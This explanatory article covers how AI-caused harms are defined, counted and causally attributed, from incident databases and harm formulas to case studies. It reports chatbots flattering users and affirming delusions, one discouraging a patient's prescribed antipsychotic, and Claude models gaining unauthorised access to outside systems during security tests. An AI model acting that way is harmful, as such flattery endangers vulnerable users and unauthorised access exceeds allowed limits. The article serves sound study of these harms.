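# How harms caused by AI systems are identified, measured and verified

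## What counts as a harm caused by an AI system

An AI system causes harm when it leaves a person, a group, property or the environment worse off than they would otherwise have been. Known cases include car crashes, wrongful arrests, discriminatory hiring and psychological injury. Regulators, courts, companies, journalists and researchers try to establish when such harm has happened, how often it happens and how much of it the system caused. They borrow most of their methods from older fields such as road safety, epidemiology and injury law, and they do not yet share a vocabulary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) states that, as of July 2025, even the term AI "incident" had no agreed definition.

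In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living outside Toronto, came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet, while talking to OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, for 300 hours over 21 days. He had no history of mental illness, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprinted New York Times report. CTV News, which obtained transcripts, reports that he questioned the chatbot more than 50 times and got replies such as "you are not crazy, you are ahead". Brooks contacted the police and security agencies to warn them. He gave up the belief after asking a rival chatbot about ChatGPT's claim. He is now suing OpenAI, and *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) recounts his allegation that the episode destroyed his reputation.

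It helps to separate five questions: whether a harm occurred, whether an AI system was involved, whether the system caused the harm, how often similar cases occur, and which part was responsible. The responsible part could be the trained model, the product built around it (the system), or the circumstances in which Brooks used the product (the context). In Brooks's case, only the involvement of an AI system is beyond dispute.

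### Incidents and near misses

A harm leaves someone or something worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers and statisticians have formalised this comparison in several competing ways. An incident is an event in which an AI system reportedly led to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Organisations disagree about whether near misses are incidents and about how severe a harm must be to count.

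The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases, has the broadest criteria. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." that implicates an AI system. The editors accept allegations from usable sources without ruling on whether they are true.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if harm actually occurs. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out its definition, under which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human or other protected rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. If the harm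 is only plausible, the event is a "hazard".

The EU AI Act is narrower, defining only a "serious incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that this covers realised harm but not near misses. Harm to health must be serious, but it can be mental as well as physical, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out.

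The table applies the three definitions to Brooks's case and to an imaginary version in which a friend steps in on the second day, before Brooks has suffered.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | AI incident | AI incident | Serious incident |
| Brooks as reported | Incident, on the strength of the allegation | Incident (harm to health) | Serious incident, if the harm to his mental health was serious and ChatGPT at least probably caused it |
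| A friend steps in on day two | Still an incident, if the danger was credible | Hazard | Outside the definition |

If ChatGPT had noticed the danger itself and stopped, even the AI Incident Database would probably not have recorded an incident. Atherton and McGregor require something independent of the system to have prevented the harm, and they do not normally count cases where a built-in safeguard worked.

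An event can also meet a legal definition without triggering a legal duty. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU market to report serious incidents. A Canadian's conversations with a general-purpose chatbot could therefore fit the definition of a serious incident without anyone having to report them under that article.

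The three bodies disagree mostly about which harms to count, and much less about what it means for a system to cause one. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to consider whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system. In its draft guidance on the Act, the European Commission (2025) treats an incident or malfunction as causal if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. It also accepts indirect links, as does the OECD's wording.

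### Kinds of harm

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) offers a framework for sorting cases, in which an AI harm has four elements: an entity that suffers, a harm or potential harm, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Hoffmann and Frase were then at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

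One framework separates harms that happened ("events") from harms that could reasonably happen ("issues"). Near misses are the most imminent kind of issue. For example, a self-driving car might fail to see a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If it runs the light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, the fault is still an issue because it could hurt someone later.

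They also divide harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, such as a broken arm, lost income or a wrecked car, and a third party can check it afterwards. Intangible harm, such as psychological injury, loss of reputation or unequal treatment, may have visible causes and effects, but an outsider cannot observe the harm itself. One event can involve both. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to wrongly accuse thousands of families of child-benefit fraud. Many fell into debt, and immigrant families were treated unequally because the model counted a second nationality as a risk factor.

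CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms. For example, they were divided over whether anyone was harmed, or only annoyed, when a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. The team eventually stopped trying to separate events from issues for intangible harms, partly because the news reports lacked the necessary detail. This matters for Brooks because the harms he alleges are largely intangible. Psychological harm was not one of the three intangible categories that CSET chose to code in the AI Incident Database. Those were detrimental content, differential treatment, and damage to rights or democratic norms.

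Harm can also be acute or diffuse. An acute harm, such as a collision, has a date and an identifiable victim. A diffuse harm is spread across many people or a long time, often so thinly that no single victim could notice it. For example, a hiring model might lower every older applicant's chances by two per cent. Incident records suit acute harm. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat a bare statistical disparity as an issue rather than an incident until someone can identify the events behind it.

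In practice, a single database entry can cover one person or many. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1106* groups several people with chatbot-related delusions, while the OECD's monitor has a separate entry for Brooks. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253* covers OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of users a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence. The number of entries therefore doesn't show the number of victims. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count harm spread over many people or deployments as an unsolved problem.

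### Cause, and which part of the system

A harm counts as an AI harm only if it would not have occurred had the AI system been absent or behaved differently. The system need not be the only cause, but its presence alone is not enough. Hoffmann and Frase contrast two crashes. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to set its brakes after a maintenance check, so its AI functions had nothing to do with the accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised her late.

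For Brooks, this leaves two claims to prove. General causation means that a kind of system can cause a kind of harm, such as long chatbot conversations causing delusions. Specific causation means that it did so in a particular case. Even if chatbots cause delusions in some people, a given heavy user might have developed them anyway. A single proven case would show that chatbots can cause delusions, but not how often they do.

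Confounding, where something else affects both the use of a system and the outcome, makes the general claim hard to establish. Suppose researchers found more delusions among people who talk to chatbots for ten hours a day. Isolation or sleeplessness could lead people to talk to chatbots that much and also make delusions more likely. Heavy use and delusions would then be correlated even if the chatbots did no harm.

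It is also unclear which part of the system was at fault. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that it considered "overly flattering and agreeable", The Logic reports. The model's tendency to flatter is therefore an obvious possible cause, but the update cannot be the whole explanation, because it was withdrawn shortly before Brooks began discussing his equation. The rival chatbot's sobering answer might mean that ChatGPT's model was the problem, but the difference could equally lie in the context, because the rival presumably received the claim without three weeks of earlier conversation.

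Assuming by default that the model caused a harm would often be a mistake. In a separate analysis of reports in the AI Incident Database, CSET identified six mechanisms by which deploying AI leads to harm. It found only a weak correlation between a model's capabilities and the risk of harm, and many incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems. CSET warned that focusing on models alone could miss failures of integration and human oversight. However, simple systems may appear often because many organisations have used them for a long time, and a collection of reports is not enough to determine whether this is the reason.

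### How often

Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Dividing harms by exposure gives a rate. Suppose users report 100 harms in a year when a chatbot holds 10 million conversations, and 200 harms the next year, when it holds 40 million. Reports doubled, but the rate fell from 10 per million conversations to 5.

Aviation safety comparisons measure deaths against the amount of travel. Air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database, and the comparison would mean little without the miles. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure. Choosing that measure is not simple for chatbots. Brooks is one user among hundreds of millions, but he accounts for 300 hours of use.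 A danger that builds up over long conversations would look tiny per user and much larger per hour of heavy use.

The rate in the invented example could also mislead. If people reported half of all harms in the first year and only a fifth in the second, the true numbers were 200 and 1,000, and the true rate *rose* from 20 per million to 25. This kind of distortion is called selection bias, and it occurs when recorded cases differ systematically from unrecorded ones. When Hoffmann and Frase examined the AI Incident Database in 2023, more than 99 per cent of its reports were in English. Brooks's case had a complete transcript, a dramatic plot and a victim willing to talk, all of which help a story get into print. A person who became quietly and lastingly depressed after using a chatbot might leave no public record.

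Even a perfectly measured rate needs a comparator, such as a human driver, the earlier procedure, or no system at all. OpenAI estimates that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users show signs of crisis each week, but some of them would have been in crisis without ChatGPT. The estimate measures prevalence, the share of users who show these signs, so it isn't enough to determine how many are worse off because of the chatbot, or whether some are better off.

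### What verification demands

A sceptic should be able to check a claim of harm without trusting the person who makes it. This requires at least a case definition that two people would apply in the same way, a record that others can inspect, and a statement of what the outcome is being compared with.

Harm is hard to define precisely. In CSET's first coding of 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the coders marked 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear or unknown. For the second edition, CSET had two annotators classify each incident independently before peer review, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. Independent coding at least shows where annotators disagree.

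The Brooks case is unusually well documented. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, studied the conversation, which runs to more than a million words (Nolan, 2025). Second-hand summaries are less reliable. The OECD monitor's page on the case, *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), includes an AI-generated rationale that lists institutionalisation among the consequences, although according to the news report this happened to other users. The rationales for individual articles also differ on whether ChatGPT malfunctioned. Readers can catch the error because the page lists the articles. OpenAI's weekly estimate comes from internal data, which outsiders cannot check in the same way.

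The comparator is the weakest part of Brooks's case. The transcript records what the chatbot wrote, but nobody can observe what would have happened to him in May without the chatbot. He had no psychiatric history, which makes an independent illness less likely but does not rule it out.

The large technical literature on measuring the ethics of AI has not supplied the tools for linking AI systems to harms. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 257 papers and extracted 791 measures of how well AI systems adhere to principles such as fairness and privacy. Fairness alone accounted for 46 per cent of the measures, and fairness, transparency, privacy and trust together for about 90 per cent. The model was assessed by 57 per cent and its output by 43 per cent, with some overlap, while only a quarter looked at the interaction between users and outputs. No one had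 empirically traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users later experienced.

Most of these measures detect hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to harm. The HONEST score, for instance, is the share of a model's completions that contain offensive language. A high score is a reason to worry about the model, but it does not show that anyone read the offensive language or was harmed by it. Only 213 of the measures, about 27 per cent, came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. One of the clearer rules of thumb, from discrimination testing, is that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the most advantaged group's.

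Two researchers independently coded the review's first 100 measures, but the lead author then handled most of the rest, so the exact percentages depend a good deal on one person's judgement. Coding is less likely to explain why the review found no traced harm. But the main search covered computing research up to August 2023 and excluded physical machines such as cars, so it left out most crash statistics and studies of patients' outcomes, which do count injuries.

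## How causation is defined and calculated

The claim that ChatGPT harmed Allan Brooks compares what happened to him in May 2025 with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have worked out what such a claim means and how much of it can be settled with data. They still disagree on some points, including some that affect which AI cases count as harm.

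### Harm as a comparison

Philosophers' most widely accepted definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turned this comparison into a formula. The formula requires a causal model of how a person's outcome depends on the action and on background facts about that person, a utility function that assigns a number to how good each outcome is for them, and a default action for comparison.

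Suppose that someone took action a in circumstances x, and that outcome y followed. The calculation starts by using what happened to work out which background facts probably held for this person. It then reruns the model with the default action d in place of a, which gives a probability for each outcome y′ that might have occurred instead. Finally it adds up how much better those outcomes would have been:

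harm = Σ P(y′ under d | a, x, y) × max(0, U(d, x, y′) − U(a, x, y))

The "max" sets the term to zero whenever the alternative would have been worse. A mirror-image formula for benefit counts those cases separately, so harm to one person never cancels a benefit to another. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the ordinary difference in average outcomes, so the average can improve even when expected harm is substantial.

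Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an unforeseeable allergic reaction, so the survival rate is the same but different patients survive.

| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
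|---|---|---|
| Would have lived untreated, and live | 50 | 40 |
| Would have lived untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |
| Would have died untreated, but live | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |

Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 saves 30 patients and harms nobody. Treatment 2 saves 40 but kills 10 who would have lived without it. Both have a net gain of 30 lives, so researchers could not distinguish them using a trial that recorded only deaths.

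The figure of 10 depends on the assumption that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered without treatment and those who would not. If only patients who would have died anyway had the allergy, treatment 2 would harm nobody. If only patients who would have recovered had it, treatment 2 would kill 20 of them. Survival would be 80 per cent in all three cases, so the amount of harm depends on the causal model, and even a perfect trial could not determine it.

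AI systems that advise experts can resemble treatment 2. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that give an expert a shortlist of possible answers and require the expert to choose from it. A shortlist can raise average accuracy, but when it omits the right answer, an expert who would have found that answer alone will get the case wrong.

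Straitouri and colleagues could calculate how often this happens from experts' unaided answers, but only by assuming that a shorter list never misleads an expert as long as it still contains the right answer. No experiment can check that assumption, because an expert can see a case for the first time only once. A weaker assumption about average success rates can be tested, but it gives only a range for how often the harm occurs. In data from two studies of human predictions, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm, so the most accurate system need not be the least harmful.

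### The choice of default action

Whether an action was harmful can depend entirely on the default. Suppose a patient with the disease above receives no treatment and dies. If a passer-by with no medical duty walked on, the natural default is no treatment, which matches what the passer-by did, so the formula gives a harm of zero. If a doctor withheld treatment 1 against clinical guidelines, the natural default is treatment 1. The patient's death shows that he would not have recovered unaided, and treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of such patients, so the doctor's harm is 0.6 on a scale where survival is worth 1.

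Richens and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing the default. They regard it as part of the question, much as a clinical trial has to specify what the control group received. In their view, "Was this harmful?" is incomplete without a stated comparison, as is "Was this treatment effective?"

For Brooks, the default could be no chatbot, a chatbot that challenged his formula on the first day, or a chatbot that behaved as its developer intended. For many users, the choice of default changes whether the chatbot is found to have caused harm. Suppose a chatbot comforts a lonely person but never advises them to see a doctor. That person may be better off than with no chatbot but worse off than with a more careful one. Two researchers who agree on every fact about that person could therefore report opposite findings because they chose different defaults.

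### Actual causation and the backup cause

Simply comparing outcomes with and without an action can mislead when a second cause would have produced the same harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of a military drone that bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to attack. The rebels would have killed everyone in the camp, so the comparison implies that the drone did the refugees no harm, which seems absurd. Philosophers use the term preemption for cases where one cause produces a harm and prevents a backup cause from producing it.

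Beckers and colleagues base their rival account on *actual causation*, the study of which events caused a particular outcome. To test a suspected cause, they change it while holding chosen other facts as they actually were. In the drone case, the rebels killed nobody because the refugees were already dead. If we hold fixed that the rebels killed nobody and remove the bomb, the refugees survive, so the bomb caused their deaths. The paper applies the same reasoning to Batman, who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body.

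On this account, an act harms someone only if it causes an outcome below a default level of wellbeing and the alternative would have led to a better one. The default separates harming from failing to help. If a diner in the United States leaves no tip, the waiter ends up below what he could reasonably expect, so the diner has harmed him. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is lower and the same act does not harm the waiter. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people will disagree about the default, but they consider this an advantage because it shows exactly where the disagreement lies.

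They apply the account to a self-driving car that detects a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. Its driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence, which injures him less badly than a collision would have. If we hold fixed the fact that no collision occurred, steering into the fence caused Bob to be injured rather than unhurt, so it harmed him. But a collision would have been worse, so the harm was not what they call "strict" harm, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle in time. If he is right and the model includes that option, the harm becomes strict.

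Richens and colleagues handle preemption differently. If Alice robs Bob moments before Eve would have, they calculate the effect of Alice's act on Bob while ignoring its effect on Eve, so the theft counts as harmful. Beckers and colleagues object that the method has no rule for which effects to ignore, so an analyst could choose them to get the desired answer. They also describe a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient, who then has a terrible and very rare allergic reaction. If the default is the standard drug, the formula gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default need not be the recommended action, and that "no drug" is the obvious comparison here.

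Richens and colleagues give their own counterexample to the rival account, which bases harm on actual causation. A soldier is drowning, and his officer does not attempt a rescue. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer does not. When testing for actual causation, an analyst may hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire, and a rescue would then have worked. The officer therefore counts as a cause of the death, and under the rival account he harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues find this implausible, since nothing the officer could have done would have saved him.

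Neither side has a definition that gives the intuitive answer in every case without some judgment from the analyst. It may be more useful to choose a definition based on what the finding is for. Suppose a chatbot gives someone dangerous instructions that lead to an injury, and a web search would have supplied the same instructions a minute later. A regulator who wants to know how many injuries a ban would prevent needs to compare outcomes with and without the chatbot, and in this case the ban would prevent none. Someone deciding who was responsible for the injury needs to know what produced it, which was the chatbot. The two definitions will usually give the same answer when there is no backup cause and the parties agree on a default.

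### The probability that a system caused a case

Both accounts require a known causal model, which nobody has for most AI harms. The best available evidence is usually a pair of rates, such as how often a harm occurs among people who use a system and among people who don't. What can be inferred from these rates about whether the system caused a particular user's harm?

The relevant quantity is the *probability of necessity*: among people who used the system and suffered the harm, the probability that the harm would not have occurred without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper whose results date from 2000, worked out the limits that data place on it. Write p for the risk among users and q for the risk among non-users, and suppose there is no confounding, so that users would have faced the risk q had they stayed away. Then the probability of necessity lies between

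max(0, p − q) / p  and  min(p, 1 − q) / p

Suppose 3 in 10,000 users (p) and 2 in 10,000 non-users (q) suffer a psychotic episode. The lower bound is (3 − 2) / 3, or one third. The upper bound is p / p, or 1, because p is far smaller than 1 − q. The system therefore caused between a third and all of the cases among its users.

The range is wide because the rates don't show how many people the system protects. Among a million users there are 300 cases, and there would have been 200 without the system. If the system never prevents an episode, those 200 people are all among the 300, and the system caused the other 100 cases. But it may also calm some people who would otherwise have become ill. For each person it protects, it must have caused one more case for the total to still be 300.

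| Episodes prevented per million users | Episodes caused per million users | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1/3 |
| 50 | 150 | 1/2 |
| 200 | 300 | 1 |

The value is exactly one third only in the top row. Epidemiologists often report that number, the excess risk divided by the total risk, as the share of cases that an exposure caused. Tian and Pearl show that this reading requires two assumptions that the literature rarely states: no confounding and no prevention.

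Civil courts often ask whether a cause was "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50 per cent. When the risk among users is more than double the risk among non-users, the lower bound on the probability that the system caused a given case exceeds 50 per cent, and the claim succeeds however many episodes the system prevents. Some American courts have required a "doubling of the risk" for this reason. A smaller increase doesn't settle the question. In the example the risk rises by half, which does not show whether the system probably caused a given case. It probably did if it prevented more than 50 of the 200 episodes that would otherwise have occurred. Evidence that a product protects people can therefore weaken a company's defence, because with the two rates fixed, the more people the product has protected, the more likely it is to have caused the episode before the court.

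When a treatment prevents harm in some people, the overall rates can hide the harm it causes in others. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, give an invented example with two groups of equal size. Treatment raises the risk of a bad outcome from 10 to 40 per cent in the first group and cuts it from 80 to 10 per cent in the second. Overall, the risk falls from 45 to 25 per cent, so the treatment looks protective, and the lower bound on the probability of necessity is zero, which is uninformative. Analysing the groups separately shows that the treatment caused at least 15 of the 25 percentage points, so the probability of necessity is at least 60 per cent. For a patient known to belong to the first group, it is at least 75 per cent.

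The same logic explains why personal details matter in a case like Brooks's. He had no psychiatric history, which suggests that his background risk was low. If chatbots raised the risk for people like him even slightly in absolute terms, they could account for most of the cases in that group. Nobody has yet measured these risks.

Confounding can make the estimate too high or too low. In the earlier example, the risk was 3 in 10,000 for users and 2 in 10,000 for non-users, which gave a lower bound of 33 per cent. If users are lonelier than non-users and would have had a risk of 2.8 in 10,000 without the system, the lower bound drops to about 7 per cent.

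Tian and Pearl construct a lawsuit in which the correction raises the probability of causation instead of lowering it. Mr A took a painkiller and died. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients given the drug died, against 14 in 1,000 without it, which suggests only a 12.5 per cent chance that the drug caused his death. The plaintiff also has records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take it. Of 1,000 who took the drug, 2 died, and of 1,000 who avoided it, 28 died.

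Those records alone suggest that the drug saves lives, but combining them with the trial shows that it killed both of the users who died. Based on the trial, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none of them had taken the drug. In the records, 28 people who avoided the drug died. Because terminally ill patients had avoided it, those 28 account for every death that would have happened without the drug. Neither of the two users who died would have died without it, so the probability that it killed Mr A is 100 per cent. Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to make the point, and real data would seldom be so clear. Still, the example shows that a trial and usage records can together settle a question that neither could settle alone.

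*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) shows how to use partial causal knowledge to narrow the bounds when a full causal model isn't available. This knowledge might include some of the factors that influence both use and outcome, or an intermediate step between them. In the paper's simulations, adding it consistently gave tighter bounds.

All of these bounds also assume that the rates are accurate. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, point out that most work assumes large enough samples, and they give a method for calculating how large the samples need to be. The problem is especially serious for rare harms. If a study followed 10,000 users and 10,000 non-users and found 3 cases among users and 2 among non-users, the difference could not be distinguished from chance.

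### Dividing harm among joint causes

When the risks from different causes add together, a harm can sometimes be divided between the model and the context in percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a harm affects 1 in 10,000 people in any case, a bad output adds 2 cases per 10,000, a vulnerable state of mind adds 3, and people with both face a risk of 6 in 10,000. If nothing prevents the harm and there is no confounding, the output accounts for two sixths of the cases among people with both, vulnerability for three sixths and background risk for one sixth.

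Suppose a harm requires both a chatbot's output and a user's vulnerability. The chatbot affirms a delusion, which would do nothing to most people, but this user is vulnerable to delusions and would have been unharmed without the affirmation. Removing either factor would have prevented all of the harm, so each accounts for 100 per cent of it. The shares correctly add up to 200 per cent, with the same harm counted under both factors, because each share measures how much harm would disappear if that factor alone were absent.

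The opposite happens when either of two causes is sufficient on its own. If a user receives the same fatal advice from two chatbots, removing either leaves the outcome unchanged, so a simple comparison attributes none of the harm to either. Some methods make the shares total 100 per cent. One is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could arrive. It would split the delusion case 50–50. But this split is a convention for dividing a total, and halving the bad outputs would still prevent half the harm, rather than the quarter that a 50 per cent share might suggest.

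Causation is harder to establish when several AI systems act together. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a method for tracing responsibility among groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors. Every participant signs each message it sends, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states the message's intended effect. The messages are stored in a record that nobody can alter without detection.

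After an accident, Audita first handles preemption by discarding any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then tests the remaining commands, and any required actions that nobody took, using the same notion of actual causation as Beckers and colleagues. Each minimal set of causes gets a grade of 1 divided by the total number of events in the set and other facts that the test holds fixed. Finally, Audita replays the incident without the suspected cause to check that the outcome would have changed.

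These grades are explicitly not shares, so they need not add up to 1. Two commands that were each necessary both score 1, for a total of 2, while two that were each sufficient on their own form a single set and score one half each. Audita separately reports whether a participant broke a rule, so an agent that caused an accident can be cleared if it followed every rule, or faulted for a violation that made no difference.

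Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, in which three solvers sent answers to an aggregator that had a declared duty when combining them. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were joint causes. A language model prompted to identify the culprit from the log had an average error of 0.589, measured as the total distance between the reported grades and the true ones. The version of Audita that works without access to the correct answers had an average error of 0.159. In 300 simulated robot accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame, whereas language-model judges assigned blame in every run, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

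The comparison favours Audita in that the "true" grades come from the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses. The test therefore measures how well each method reproduces that definition, which a judge that names one culprit cannot do when there are two. The definition matters a great deal, since findings of culpability flipped in about 70 per cent of cases when Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the participants' duties. The Shapley value, with an error of 0.223, came closer to the "true" grades than the language-model judge did, and it beat Audita on the smallest model tested.

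Audita also requires exact replays and a record of every influence between participants. These conditions are realistic for some automated factories but not for chatbot users, because the log does not include a user's isolation, sleep or conversations with friends, and nobody can replay a person's behavior exactly.

### How people assign causality

Jurors, journalists and the public rarely use any of these formulas. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online experiments on how British and American participants judge causes when an AI system is involved. Each participant read a short story in which an AI and a human user contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated every party from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and how far it could have foreseen the result. They also judged how likely the loss would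 have been without each party.

When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to get it by hacking, participants rated the AI as more of a cause of the loss than the user, at about 80 against 51. When the user ordered the hacking, they rated the user higher, at 82 against 62 for the AI. But in this second scenario, they thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without the AI as without the user, so their ratings evidently depended on more than whether the harm would have occurred otherwise. Carro and Lagnado think the likely explanation is perceived autonomy, since an AI that follows orders may seem more like a tool than an accomplice.

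Swapping the roles supports this. When an AI ordered a human to hack the accounts, participants still rated the human as more causal, at about 84 to the AI's 56. When the AI asked only for money and the human chose to hack, the gap widened to more than 60 points. Participants excused a human for following an AI's instructions less than they excused an AI for following a human's.

Another experiment added a developer who had either ignored worrying safety tests or skipped them. Participants rated the developer as highly causal despite its distance from the crime. Ratings of the AI barely changed, but ratings of the user fell, most clearly when the user's request had been innocent. The last experiment divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the request was innocent, the tool scored 78 and the language model 69. The user's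 score dropped from 51 to 25, although the user had done nothing different.

The ratings regularly added up to more than 100. In the last experiment, the three averages totalled 172 for the innocent request and 197 for the order to hack. Participants used separate scales and weren't told to divide a fixed amount, so the totals don't show that they would refuse to divide one if asked. Still, totals above 100 fit the logic of joint causes better than a forced split would.

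The stories were fictional, all involved the same crime, and spelled out who did what, which real cases seldom do. Even so, describing one product as two components halved the score participants gave its user, which is a reason for caution about relying on lay judgement to apportion responsibility.

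## Investigating a single case

Investigators usually receive suspected AI harms one at a time, before anyone has measured the rates needed to calculate a probability of necessity. They have to secure the record, put events in order, list the possible causes of the outcome, and test as many of them as the evidence allows.

### Preserving the evidence

A chatbot's reply depends on the user's last message, the earlier conversation, memories stored from other chats, hidden instructions from the company, the model version, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A screenshot captures little of this, so an investigator needs the complete log with timestamps, the account's settings and stored memories, and the exact model version. If the system is an agent, meaning it carries out tasks by itself, the log should also include the commands it issued and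 the responses it received. Investigators need to collect these records quickly, because users delete chats and companies replace models.

Families who sue over a death may obtain the full record through the courts, but a doctor usually sees only what the patient chooses to share. Some patients admit to using a chatbot but don't reveal what they told it, which *The Parallel Consultation* describes as missing clinical evidence.

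Complete archives also let investigators correct their own mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. Staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August and found a fourth incident, from January. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case of similar severity. If Anthropic had kept only the transcripts that first seemed relevant, staff would probably have missed the fourth incident.

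The investigator next builds a timeline that combines the chat log with other information about the person's life, including sleep, drug use, medication and warnings from friends. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that mental health risk in chatbot use develops over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point. An investigator who reads only the final exchange could miss the period when the risk developed.

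A timeline can support a causal claim without proving it. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Her parents had found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. The messages came before the crisis, as they must have if they helped cause it. But she had also stopped sleeping, probably had a viral illness, was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks, and had a family history of mood disorders. About two months later she had a depressive episode, and she was diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which could have caused the first episode without any chatbot.

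### A manic episode with a full transcript

The best-documented clinical case so far comes from London. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) is based on a clinical assessment, accounts from people close to the patient, and the transcript of a long conversation with ChatGPT-4o. The patient was a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. About a week before he came to the emergency department, he had taken roughly 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, a liquid preparation of psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in six nights. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study its link with AI.

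He used the chatbot for what he called "post-psychedelic integration". When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it told him he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, and treated his question as a sign that he still had insight. After he reached hospital, it told him that other people could mistake a spiritual experience for an illness. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed.

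Some replies were more cautious. The chatbot advised him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to publish a two-hour recording of his thoughts. Shah and Morrin judged the chatbot highly supportive overall, but they quoted highlights and did not report how many replies were affirming and how many cautious. Nothing in the transcript shows the patient asking for flattery, though he might have done so in another chat Shah and Morrin could not see.

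The transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, but it can't establish that the chatbot made him ill. In the same week, he took psilocybin and the other drugs, slept too little, and was under stress over work, gambling debts and a bereavement. Each of these can contribute to mania or psychosis. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause, and he was diagnosed with a substance-induced manic episode.

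His recovery doesn't show which cause was responsible either. The hospital's care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT", and he improved over the next two weeks. But he had also stopped taking recreational drugs, started olanzapine, received sleeping pills and begun psychological treatment. Any of these changes, or time alone, could explain the improvement.

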